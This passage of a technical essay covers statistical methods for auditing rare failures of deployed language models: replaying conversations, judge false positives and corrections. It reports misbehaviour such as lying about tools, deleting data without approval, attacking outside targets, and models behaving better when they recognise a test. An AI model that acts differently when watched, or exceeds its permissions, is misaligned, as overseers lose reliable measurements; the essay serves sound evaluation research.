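The auditor knows nothing about r, the failure rate in the traffic left out of the sample. If that traffic is 1% of the total (w) and the failure rate in the rest (q) is 1 in 10,000, the overall rate p is between 0.99 and 101 per 10,000. Leaving out 1% of traffic can therefore make an estimate at most about 1% too high, but it can make it about 100 times too low. Williams and colleagues probably excluded far more than 1% of use from their ChatGPT data.

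The audited traffic may also be old. To forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates for 12–26 March 2026, Williams and colleagues used people's conversations with GPT-5.2 from between 11 December and 31 January. They found that failure rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest sampling only the most recent traffic.

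Users may also adapt by bringing harder tasks to a more capable model, and logs of older conversations don't contain those tasks. The measurement of GPT-5.4 ended three weeks after release, so it provides little evidence about slower changes in user behaviour.

Measured failure rates also depend on the conditions in which the model runs. A regenerated answer may rely on web search results that have changed. Separate filters may block some bad answers before users see them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives this as a reason to expect actual violation rates to be lower than its simulated ones. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

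### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The study by Williams and colleagues is the best available evidence on the size of these errors, because it compares forecasts with what happened after release. Their method, deployment simulation, takes a random conversation with the previous model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. The share of replies graded as showing a failure type is the forecast of its rate in deployment. Simulating several further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

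The study covers about 1.3 million conversations: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These sample sizes don't explain every published rate. GPT-5's measured rate of extremist content is 0.1 per 100,000, but a single case in 200,000 conversations would be 0.5 per 100,000. The simulated rates are consistent with samples of about 200,000.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. Williams and colleagues registered them on 6 March, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

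The study mostly measures error as a factor. For a forecast f and a measured rate r, the *symmetric multiplicative error* is the larger of f/r and r/f. If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. Their relative errors are 50% and 100%, so the overestimate would count as twice as bad under relative error.

### How good the forecasts were

Across three releases, 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured rates on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of 2 of the measured rate and 19 were within a factor of 5. The remaining forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21.

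Simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For disallowed kinds of content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

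With only thirteen changes, the exact 95% intervals for the two success rates are wide and overlap (64% to 99.8% and 25% to 81%). The methods disagreed on five of the changes, and simulation was right on all five. If each method had been equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. Three of the five changes concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts produced no failures from any model and so gave no indication of the direction of change.

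A simpler forecast, which assumes that every rate stays where it was for the previous model, did about as well as simulation on GPT-5.4 overall. Simulation was more accurate on 11 of 20 types, but the registered test showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The p-value was 0.20 before Williams and colleagues corrected the inputs, including a mistyped rate for fabricated facts that had made the simpler forecast look worse.

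Simulation forecast the new rate more accurately than last month's measured rate did on 8 of the 11 failure types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on those 11 types. The result is still a reason to run simulations, since a developer mainly wants warning of large changes, though it doesn't justify trusting each simulated rate more than last month's measured one.

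### How much of the error was chance

The Chernoff and union bounds can separate bad luck from bad simulation. Treat each measured rate as the true one, and suppose that the simulation were perfect. With n = 200,000 and 20 types, all 20 forecasts would then have relative errors below

√(3 ln(800)/(np))

with at least 95% probability, where 800 is 2 × 20/0.05. The table compares this limit with the actual errors for eight types. Rates are per 100,000 answers.

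| Failure type | Forecast | Measured | Relative error | Chernoff limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | −95% | 53% |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | −72% | over 100% |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | −67% | 56% |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | −61% | 18% |
| Claims of real-world experience | 15.4 | 34.5 | −55% | 54% |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | −42% | 40% |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | +37% | 20% |
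| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | −4% | 22% |

Six of the 20 forecasts are outside their limits, some only just, and the measured rates also have sampling error. If we allow for that error by putting Chernoff bounds on all 40 estimates, three clear failures remain: calculator hacking, fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. But these bounds are loose. A direct comparison of the counts rules out chance for all six, because each gap would have a probability below 1 in 10,000 if the simulated and real rates were equal.

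The size of a forecast's error is a poor guide to whether chance caused it. The extremism forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5, but it rests on about two simulated cases, and one error that large among 20 types could be due to chance. The forecast for concealed uncertainty was off by a factor of only 1.4, but it rests on nearly 700 simulated cases, so chance can't explain the error.

A perfect simulation of this size would have had a median error of about 1.1, compared with 1.5 for the actual forecasts. Sampling accounts for about 8% of the sum of squared log errors, or 19% excluding calculator hacking. Simulating more conversations would have done little to reduce most of the remaining error.

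The running example's standard leads to the same conclusion. By the exact calculation, 200,000 draws are enough to estimate 20 rates within 50% if each is above about 19 per 100,000. Ten of the measured rates are above that level. Sampling error should cause at least one of those ten forecasts to miss by more than 50% in fewer than 5% of audits, but four of them missed by more than that.

### What the detection threshold promised

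Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's real traffic above their detection threshold of about 0.003%, and the audit found none. The union bound allows each of the ten possible new kinds a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A 0.5% chance requires an expected count of 20, and dividing 20 by 700,000 gives the threshold.

This calculation applies to the sample drawn after release. A simulation of 200,000 replies has a threshold of 20/200,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is also the floor in the running example. According to OpenAI's summary, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, the simulation would contain one case on average and none at all 37% of the time, so 1 in 200,000 is closer to the limit for observing a behaviour at all than to the limit for measuring its rate.

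The threshold of 1 in 10,000 holds only for failures that are as common in the simulation as in deployment. Calculator hacking occurred at 3.5 times that rate in GPT-5.4's deployment, but the simulation contained about three cases. If this had been a new failure, an audit that needed ten cases would have missed it. The union bound puts the chance of such a miss below 0.5%, but it assumes that the sample is drawn from the deployment distribution.

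Simulation can find new failures when it reproduces them faithfully. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was much more common, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have caught it before release. They checked this afterwards, and only for this one fairly common behaviour.

### Environment and prompts

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

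forecast/measured = (own replay/measured) × (forecast/own replay)

The "own replay" rate is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.4 conversations in the simulator. The prompts match deployment, so any gap between this rate and the measured one comes from the simulated environment or chance. The forecast differs from the own replay rate because it uses GPT-5.2's conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves users. They have since fixed it. The two sources of error can push a forecast in opposite directions and partly cancel,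 so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) applies a similar check to GPT-5.5. For each failure type, it shows the range that would contain about 90% of errors if the simulator were perfect and errors came only from chance. For disallowed content, the median error was 1.2 and most errors fell within that range. For misaligned behaviour such as deception, the median was 1.5 and several types fell outside it.

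The same system card compares simulations of two models with each other rather than with real traffic. If the simulator multiplies both models' rates by the same factor, that factor cancels out of the ratio. On this basis, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5. But the factors will differ if one model uses a badly simulated tool more often than the other. OpenAI also tested each change at a significance level of 10% without correcting for the number of tests, which would produce up to two false alarms on average among 20 types.

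Tools are hardest to simulate when the model is an agent, which may read files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the audit is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. A judging model was shown a real and a simulated run and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

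A score near 50% means the judge can't tell the runs apart on average, but it doesn't bound the error for a rare failure. If 1 real task in 1,000 contained a stray password that the agent might misuse, and the simulator always left it out, the score would hardly change.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

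Forecasts from WildChat were better than the age of its data would suggest. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, they had an average error of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a failure type. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, although none of the original chats could have contained it.

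Forecast errors vary widely. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the forecasts were off by no more than a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). For six failure types involving agents and tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so the sample contains little of the work that people now give to agents. Replaying all one million chats would cut the sampling error by two thirds but would not fix this problem.

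### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the auditor's sample comes from the wrong population, even if every prompt is realistic. Williams and colleagues used a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether the model's conversations were tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of conventional tests. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the obvious clues.

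The effect of test recognition on an audit depends on which conversations the model recognises. Suppose a model recognises 10% of audited conversations as tests and never fails in them. If those conversations are a random 10%, the audit understates every failure rate by only 10%. But if the model recognises exactly the situations in which it would otherwise fail, recognising 1 conversation in 10,000 is enough to completely hide a failure at the floor rate.

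There is some reason to expect such an overlap. In a forum reply about the study, Williams and colleagues say that tool errors and other unexpected events trigger remarks about being tested, in both real and simulated traffic. In their paper, they note that unexpected tool failures also often induce misaligned behaviour.

Newer models remark more often that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chance doesn't explain that gap well, but Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

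Astra's 9.6% is about 5,200 runs. If it had suppressed severe misbehaviour in 39 of them (0.75%), the two models' true rates would be equal. OpenAI checked the tasks in which neither model showed awareness and still found 57% fewer severe flags for Astra. That is good evidence against this explanation, but the check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

Other tests of Astra were less realistic. The evaluation company Apollo Research found remarks about being tested in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

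A measured rate can also be too high because the model recognizes the test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security exercises whose instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and it often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, its rate in deployment would be lower. Auditors therefore can't correct for recognition by always raising the estimate.

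### Adding a shift factor to a sampling bound

Suppose the auditor knows that deployment changes each prevalence by at most a factor S, so that p is between q/S and Sq. If q̂ is also within a relative error ε of q, then

q̂/(S(1 + ε)) ≤ p ≤ Sq̂/(1 − ε)

The factors multiply, or add on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the resulting range for p, in cases per 10,000, when the estimate is 1 per 10,000. The factor of 2.5 is the worst error that Williams and colleagues expected with a perfect environment, and 21 is the worst they observed.

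| Shift factor S | Range with ε = 50% | Range with ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 to 2.0 | 0.91 to 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 to 3.0 | 0.61 to 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.27 to 5.0 | 0.36 to 2.8 |
| 21 | 0.03 to 42 | 0.04 to 23 |

Reducing the relative error from 50% to 10% takes 25 times as many draws, or 20 million instead of 802,000 by the Chernoff formula. With a shift factor of 2.5, the top of the range would still be nearly eight times the bottom, so the money would be better spent on improving the simulator.

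The sample must also be S times larger, because a failure whose deployment rate is at the floor may be S times rarer in the audited population. With S = 2.5, the running example needs about 2 million draws instead of 802,000.

A shift factor S can be found from the traffic alone if the model responds to each kind of conversation in the same way in the audit and in deployment. If no kind is more than S times as common in deployment as in the audit, then p is at most Sq for every failure type, because each kind contributes its share of traffic times its failure rate, and no share grows by more than a factor of S. This holds for all failure types at once, so it needs no union bound. However, there is no finite S if the audit excluded a kind of conversation that occurs in deployment, and the argument does not cover a faulty simulator.

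Usually S has to come from past releases, which makes it an estimate too. Suppose an auditor takes the worst error from each of three past releases and uses the largest as S. If the next release is like a random draw from the same series, its worst error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, so it exceeds S with probability 1/4. If the sampling bound also has a 5% chance of failing, the union bound guarantees only 70% confidence overall. Reducing the chance of exceeding S to 5% takes 19 past releases.

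The 60 forecasts in the study provide less information than forecasts for 60 separate releases would, because forecasts for one release share a simulator and a set of conversations. The releases aren't interchangeable either. OpenAI changed its simulator so much after the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it considered a fair comparison with the real rates infeasible. Each such improvement probably makes S smaller, but also makes the old measurements of S less relevant.

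The 95% confidence that the stated ranges hold for all 20 types therefore depends on the shift being no larger than the assumed S. The auditor should report S separately, with the evidence for it, so that readers can substitute their own value. After release, a random sample of deployed outputs removes the need for S, but only for the traffic and weeks the sample covers.

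## Labelling errors at low prevalence

Even a random sample of deployed outputs gives the wrong failure rates if the judge mislabels them. In a large audit, the judge is usually another language model. For each type of failure, the judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of failing outputs it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of non-failing outputs it flags.

### Why false positives dominate

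A share p of outputs shows the failure, and the judge flags a share s of those. The remaining 1 − p do not show it, and the judge flags a share f of those. The measured rate is therefore

m = s·p + f(1 − p)

Missed failures can lower the measured rate by at most the true failure rate, p, while false positives raise it by almost f, the fraction of harmless outputs wrongly flagged, however small p is. The table shows results for a judge that catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000.

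| True prevalence | Measured rate | Overestimate | Flagged outputs that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 1.1 times | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 times | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 11 times | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.101% | 101 times | 1% |

At the floor of 1 in 10,000, a judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.99%. This judge's accuracy is lower, at 99.9%, even though that is excellent by the usual standards.

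*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem at Pinterest, where a system labels a weighted random sample of content every day and estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, missed violations and false positives cancel out at a prevalence of about 1%. The measured rate is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

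False positives also make changes in the true rate harder to detect. If the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the measured rate in the table rises only from 11 to 12 in 10,000.

A low measured rate limits the false-positive rate, because m can't be smaller than f(1 − p). Williams and colleagues measured awareness of being tested at 2.2 per 100,000 answers, so apart from sampling error, their judge's false-positive rate for that type was at most about 2.2 per 100,000. But false positives could still account for most of the measured rate.

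### Why a larger sample does not help

If the sampled outputs are independent, the Chernoff bound still applies to the flags, but it guarantees an estimate close to the flag rate m instead of the true rate p. With the judge in the table and a failure whose true rate is at the floor of 1 per 10,000, a sample of 100,000 typically gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 13 per 10,000. A sample of ten million narrows the interval to between 10.8 and 11.2.

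Random labelling errors don't cancel out, because nearly all outputs are harmless and every error on a harmless output adds to the failure count. Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote can remove many of these errors, but not a mistake the judge makes every time, such as treating any passage from a crime novel as real advice on committing a crime. A larger sample doesn't help with that mistake, because the number of such passages grows in proportion to the sample.

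Using several judges helps only where their mistakes differ. Dobi and colleagues compared a majority vote of three language models with a single trained human reviewer. The majority vote's false-positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the reviewer's in one policy area and 0.6 points higher in another. Test sets like these probably contain more borderline material than ordinary traffic, but even 0.6 points is 60 times the floor in the running example.

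### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows s and f can solve the equation for p:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In a sample of 802,000 outputs, the judge in the table flags about 882, of which 802 are false positives. Subtracting those leaves the 80 real failures.

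The difficulty is that 80 is a small difference between two large numbers. If the auditor's figure for f is 5% too high, the correction removes 40 flags too many and halves the estimate. Measuring f takes a *calibration set*, a group of outputs with trusted human labels. With n₀ outputs that people have correctly labelled as free of the failure, the standard error of f is about √(f/n₀). For a 95% margin of at most εp, the auditor needs

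n₀ = 1.96² f/(ε²p²)

With f = 0.001, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.0001, a single failure type requires about 1.5 million negatives. By the same approximation, an audit labelled entirely by people requires only about 154,000 outputs. For a given judge, n₀ grows as 1/p², so a failure ten times rarer requires a hundred times as many negatives.

With those 1.5 million negatives, uncertainty about f alone accounts for the whole error margin, leaving none for sampling error in the audit. False flags also increase that sampling error. Even if the auditor knew f exactly, the judge would have to label 1.7 million outputs. If the calibration set and the audit sample are the same size, each needs about 3.2 million.

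By the rule of three, showing that f is at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 negatives with no false flags. Real calibration sets are far smaller. *MemoReason* (2026), a test of how models reason from supplied documents, checked its judge against human labels on 200 examples and found no disagreements. It reports a 95% lower limit of 98.2% on the judge's accuracy, for both matching and non-matching answers. That still allows a false-positive rate of up to 1.8%, which is 180 times the floor. The limits are also slightly too favourable, because the 200 examples were split between the two kinds of answer.

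With too few negatives, the corrected rate can fall below zero. In the running example, this happens about 36% of the time with 10,000 negatives and an audit sample of 802,000. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated its judge's specificity (1 − f) on a set of films from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates for that set were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative corrected rates with zero. Its judge had an estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%, so any measured rate below that becomes zero. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a zero, because it doesn't come from a count of zero.

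*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the error from both the audit and the calibration set. In simulations with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity, 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

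They also give a rule for dividing the calibration labels between positives and negatives, but it uses the measured rate instead of the true one. This substitution is reasonable for common outcomes. For a failure at the floor and a judge with 90% sensitivity, however, the rule gives about 92 negatives per positive, while the best ratio is about 1,050 to 1.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias approaches the smallest change that the system should detect. When a rate rises suspiciously, the system relabels the same items and experts review the most influential positives. Dobi and colleagues note that when labelling quality limits an estimate, more samples alone won't make it more trustworthy.

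### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses them as direct evidence about prevalence. People label a random part of the sample, and the judge labels all of it. Let h be the share of the human-labelled part that people flag, and c the share of the same part that the judge flags. The estimate is

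p̂ = h + λ(m̂ − c)

where m̂ is the judge's rate on the rest of the sample. The original method sets λ to 1, which subtracts the judge's average error from its measured rate. A tuned version chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so an unreliable judge gets little weight.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. On human votes between pairs of chatbots, the tuned version's intervals were about a third as wide. But the true rates in those comparisons were near 50%, and the paper's simulations go no lower than 10%.

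The table applies their variance formulas to one failure type at the floor, with a relative error of 50% and 95% confidence. It assumes that the judge misses no failures and provides unlimited free labels.

| Method | Human labels if f = 1 in 1,000 | Human labels if f = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People label a random sample, no judge | 154,000 | 154,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.5 million | 154,000 |
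| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.5 million | 154,000 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 140,000 | 77,000 |

At the higher false-positive rate, the best λ is about 0.09, so the tuned method gives the judge's labels very little weight. For rare failures, the share of human labels the judge saves is roughly its sensitivity times the share of its flags that are correct, which here is 100% × 9% = 9%. A judge is therefore of little use in this design unless its false-positive rate is close to or below the prevalence.

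Judges often fail this kind of test even when the outcome is common. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. They then compared using human labels to calibrate the judge with using them to grade answers directly. Calibration needed fewer labels for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and graded model, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a separate exam whose questions include images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as grading directly, and more judge calls cannot remove the calibration error.

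Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. Those gains are useful when labels are scarce, but small compared with the tenfold gap in the table.

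Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. It stays unbiased when the calibration set and the audit have different prevalences, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the prevalences differ. They often do, because auditors add extra failures to the calibration set when failures are rare. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested Rogan–Gladen by varying the share of positives in the calibration set from 30% to 70%, while the true rate in the test data stayed near 51%. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points. However, a bias of 0.7 points would still be 70 times the floor.

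The condition that error rates stay the same often fails between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where the first was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When both models shared one calibration set, the corrected estimates put the first model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and neither 95% interval included zero. Both judges were much worse at grading the first model's answers. In an audit of rare failures, a far smaller mismatch would be enough to mislead. If f is 10 per 10,000 for one model and 12 for the next, shared calibration creates a false difference of 2 per 10,000, which is twice the floor.

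### Checking every flagged output by hand

Only flagged outputs can be false positives, so people can remove the false positives by reading only the flagged outputs. In the running example, the judge flags about 882 of 802,000 outputs for each type at the floor. Twenty such types would require about 17,600 human checks, compared with 16 million if people labelled every output for every type.

The reviewers must still be accurate, because about ten of every eleven flagged outputs are harmless. In one of Pinterest's test sets, the panel of models wrongly flagged fewer acceptable items than a single trained reviewer did, by 2.7 percentage points, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of them. At that rate, a reviewer would wrongly confirm about 22 of the 802 false positives, which would raise the estimate by 27%. Reviewers may also defer to the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know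 When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and that it had too few labels to rule out an effect. An auditor can reduce this risk by hiding the verdict and mixing unflagged outputs with the flagged ones.

The number of confirmed failures divided by n estimates s·p, so this method gives no information about the failures the judge missed. A filter before the judge has the same effect. In the study of Claude conversations, for example, the model rated only those that had passed a screening step.

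The standard remedy in document retrieval is to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged items (studied in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, 2012). Lawyers call the share of unflagged documents that should have been flagged *elusion* (*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, 2021). Adding the estimated number of missed cases to the confirmed cases gives an estimate of the total.

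When failures are rare, the judge's misses are also hard to measure. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a random sample of flagged posts is enough to estimate the share of correct flags, but that finding misses at a rate of around 1 in 1,000 takes a very large sample. If prevalence is at the floor of 1 in 10,000 and the judge misses half of all failures, one unflagged output in 20,000 is a failure. Estimating total prevalence to within 50% then requires people to read about 85,000 unflagged outputs, more than half of what an audit without a judge would need. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains no failures, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the floor.

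Small second-stage samples can produce absurd results. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. In each test condition, the paper used GPT-5 to recheck 50 answers that its judge had passed, then applied the miss rate to about 2,800 answers, so each miss in the sample counted as 56. One model had the lowest rate of confirmed hallucinations, 0.97%, and the highest corrected rate, 96.0%. GPT-5 had failed answers for including sound medical detail that was absent from three retrieved passages, so the model with the longest answers did worst. The paper reports the uncorrected rates as its main result.

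An auditor can instead measure sensitivity on known failures. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), 100 known failures are enough to measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. But at the floor rate of about 1 in 10,000, finding 100 natural failures means reading about a million outputs. The auditor can't use failures that the judge found, because the judge's sensitivity on those is 100% by definition. Invented examples take little effort to write, but they may be easier to recognise than real failures.

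### When the judge flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a Singapore coffee brand's ordering assistant using simulated customers. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality check marked none as failed, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects. The assistant sometimes placed orders without clear confirmation or lost track of the cart's contents.

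The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover these defects. With m = 0 its numerator is −f, so the corrected rate is zero or negative for any useful judge. The rule of three doesn't solve the problem either, because it limits only s·p. After 100 conversations without a flag, s·p is at most about 3%. If the sensitivity is 90%, the prevalence is at most 3.3%, but if the sensitivity is 3% or less, every conversation could contain a defect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true rate has no upper limit without independent human data.

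In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes described faults with confirmations or the cart. But its scoring form had no category for such faults, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The quality check also ignored those scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An auditor should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole process that produces the final count, for example by inserting known failures at the start.

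A tested lower limit on sensitivity makes zero-count bounds usable again. If none of the 802,000 outputs is flagged for a given one of the 20 failure types, the upper limit of 0.75 per 100,000 applies to s·p, the sensitivity times the true rate. If s is at least 78%, the upper limit on p is 0.96 per 100,000. The chance that s is below 78% adds to the error probability of this limit.

The human labels can be wrong too. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 of the assistant's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed.

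### Separate error rates for each failure type

A judge may rarely make mistakes about threats but often make them about fabricated facts, so each of the M types has its own s and f. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) uses a model to apply several labels to Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. Correcting for the model's errors lowered the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%, but raised that of market commentary from 56.0% to 57.1%. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator's labels as the standard and 24.0% with the other's.

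The simultaneous guarantee has to cover the calibration as well as the audit, so 20 types require 60 estimates: 20 measured rates, 20 false-positive rates and 20 sensitivities. If these share the 5% error probability equally, each gets 0.083%, and the number of negatives needed to measure a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 rises from 1.5 million to about 4.5 million. At that size, uncertainty in the false-positive rate again uses the whole 50% margin, leaving none for other errors. Splitting the error probability this way relies on the union bound, which holds even if one flaw in the judge affects several types at once.

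The auditor can use the same negatives for every type, because a random output is free of almost every rare failure. People would still have to check each negative for all 20 types, which makes 90 million judgments, so checking the flagged outputs by hand takes much less work. Known failures can't be shared across types, so at 100 per type the auditor needs about 2,000. For any type that has never appeared, the auditor has to invent all 100.

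## Sampling that favours likely failures

When a failure occurs at the floor rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor who samples at random spends nearly every check on outputs without it. Auditors usually have some idea of where failures occur, and a classifier that takes little compute can score a whole log for risk. They can then sample risky outputs more often and give each one less weight in the estimate. The 1/p lower bound for plain sampling doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the auditor learns only whether each randomly drawn output failed.

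### The weighted estimator

Suppose a log holds N outputs, and yᵢ is 1 if output i fails and 0 if it does not. On each draw, the auditor picks output i with a probability πᵢ chosen in advance. Plain sampling would pick it with probability 1/N. The *weight* of the output is the ratio of the plain probability to the chosen one:

wᵢ = 1/(Nπᵢ)

An output that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be under ordinary sampling has a weight of 1/50. The estimate p̂ is the average of wᵢyᵢ over the n draws.

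The estimate p̂ is unbiased because the expected value of a single draw is p. Output i is drawn with probability πᵢ and contributes wᵢyᵢ, or yᵢ/(Nπᵢ). In the product of the probability and the contribution, πᵢ cancels, and summing over the log gives the number of failing outputs divided by N, which is p. This requires every failing output to have some chance of selection, so reading only the 10,000 riskiest outputs does not give an unbiased estimate for the whole log.

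The average of the squared contribution is p·w̄, where w̄ is the average weight of all the failing outputs in the log. The relative standard error is therefore

√((w̄/p − 1)/n)

Under plain sampling, w̄ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The number of draws needed changes in proportion to w̄. If every failing output is 100 times as likely to be drawn as under plain sampling, the auditor needs about a hundredth of the draws. An auditor who drew only failing outputs would have no sampling error, but would need to know every failure already.

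### A two-stratum example

A *stratum* is a part of the population that the auditor samples separately. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, and a classifier flags 1% of outputs that include 90% of the failures. The failure rate is then 0.9% among flagged outputs and about 1 in 99,000 among the rest. The auditor estimates each rate and combines them according to the size of each stratum:

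p̂ = 0.01 · (flagged rate) + 0.99 · (unflagged rate)

The table shows four ways to divide 30,000 draws. The last column shows how much a single unflagged failure adds to the estimate, as a percentage of the true prevalence.

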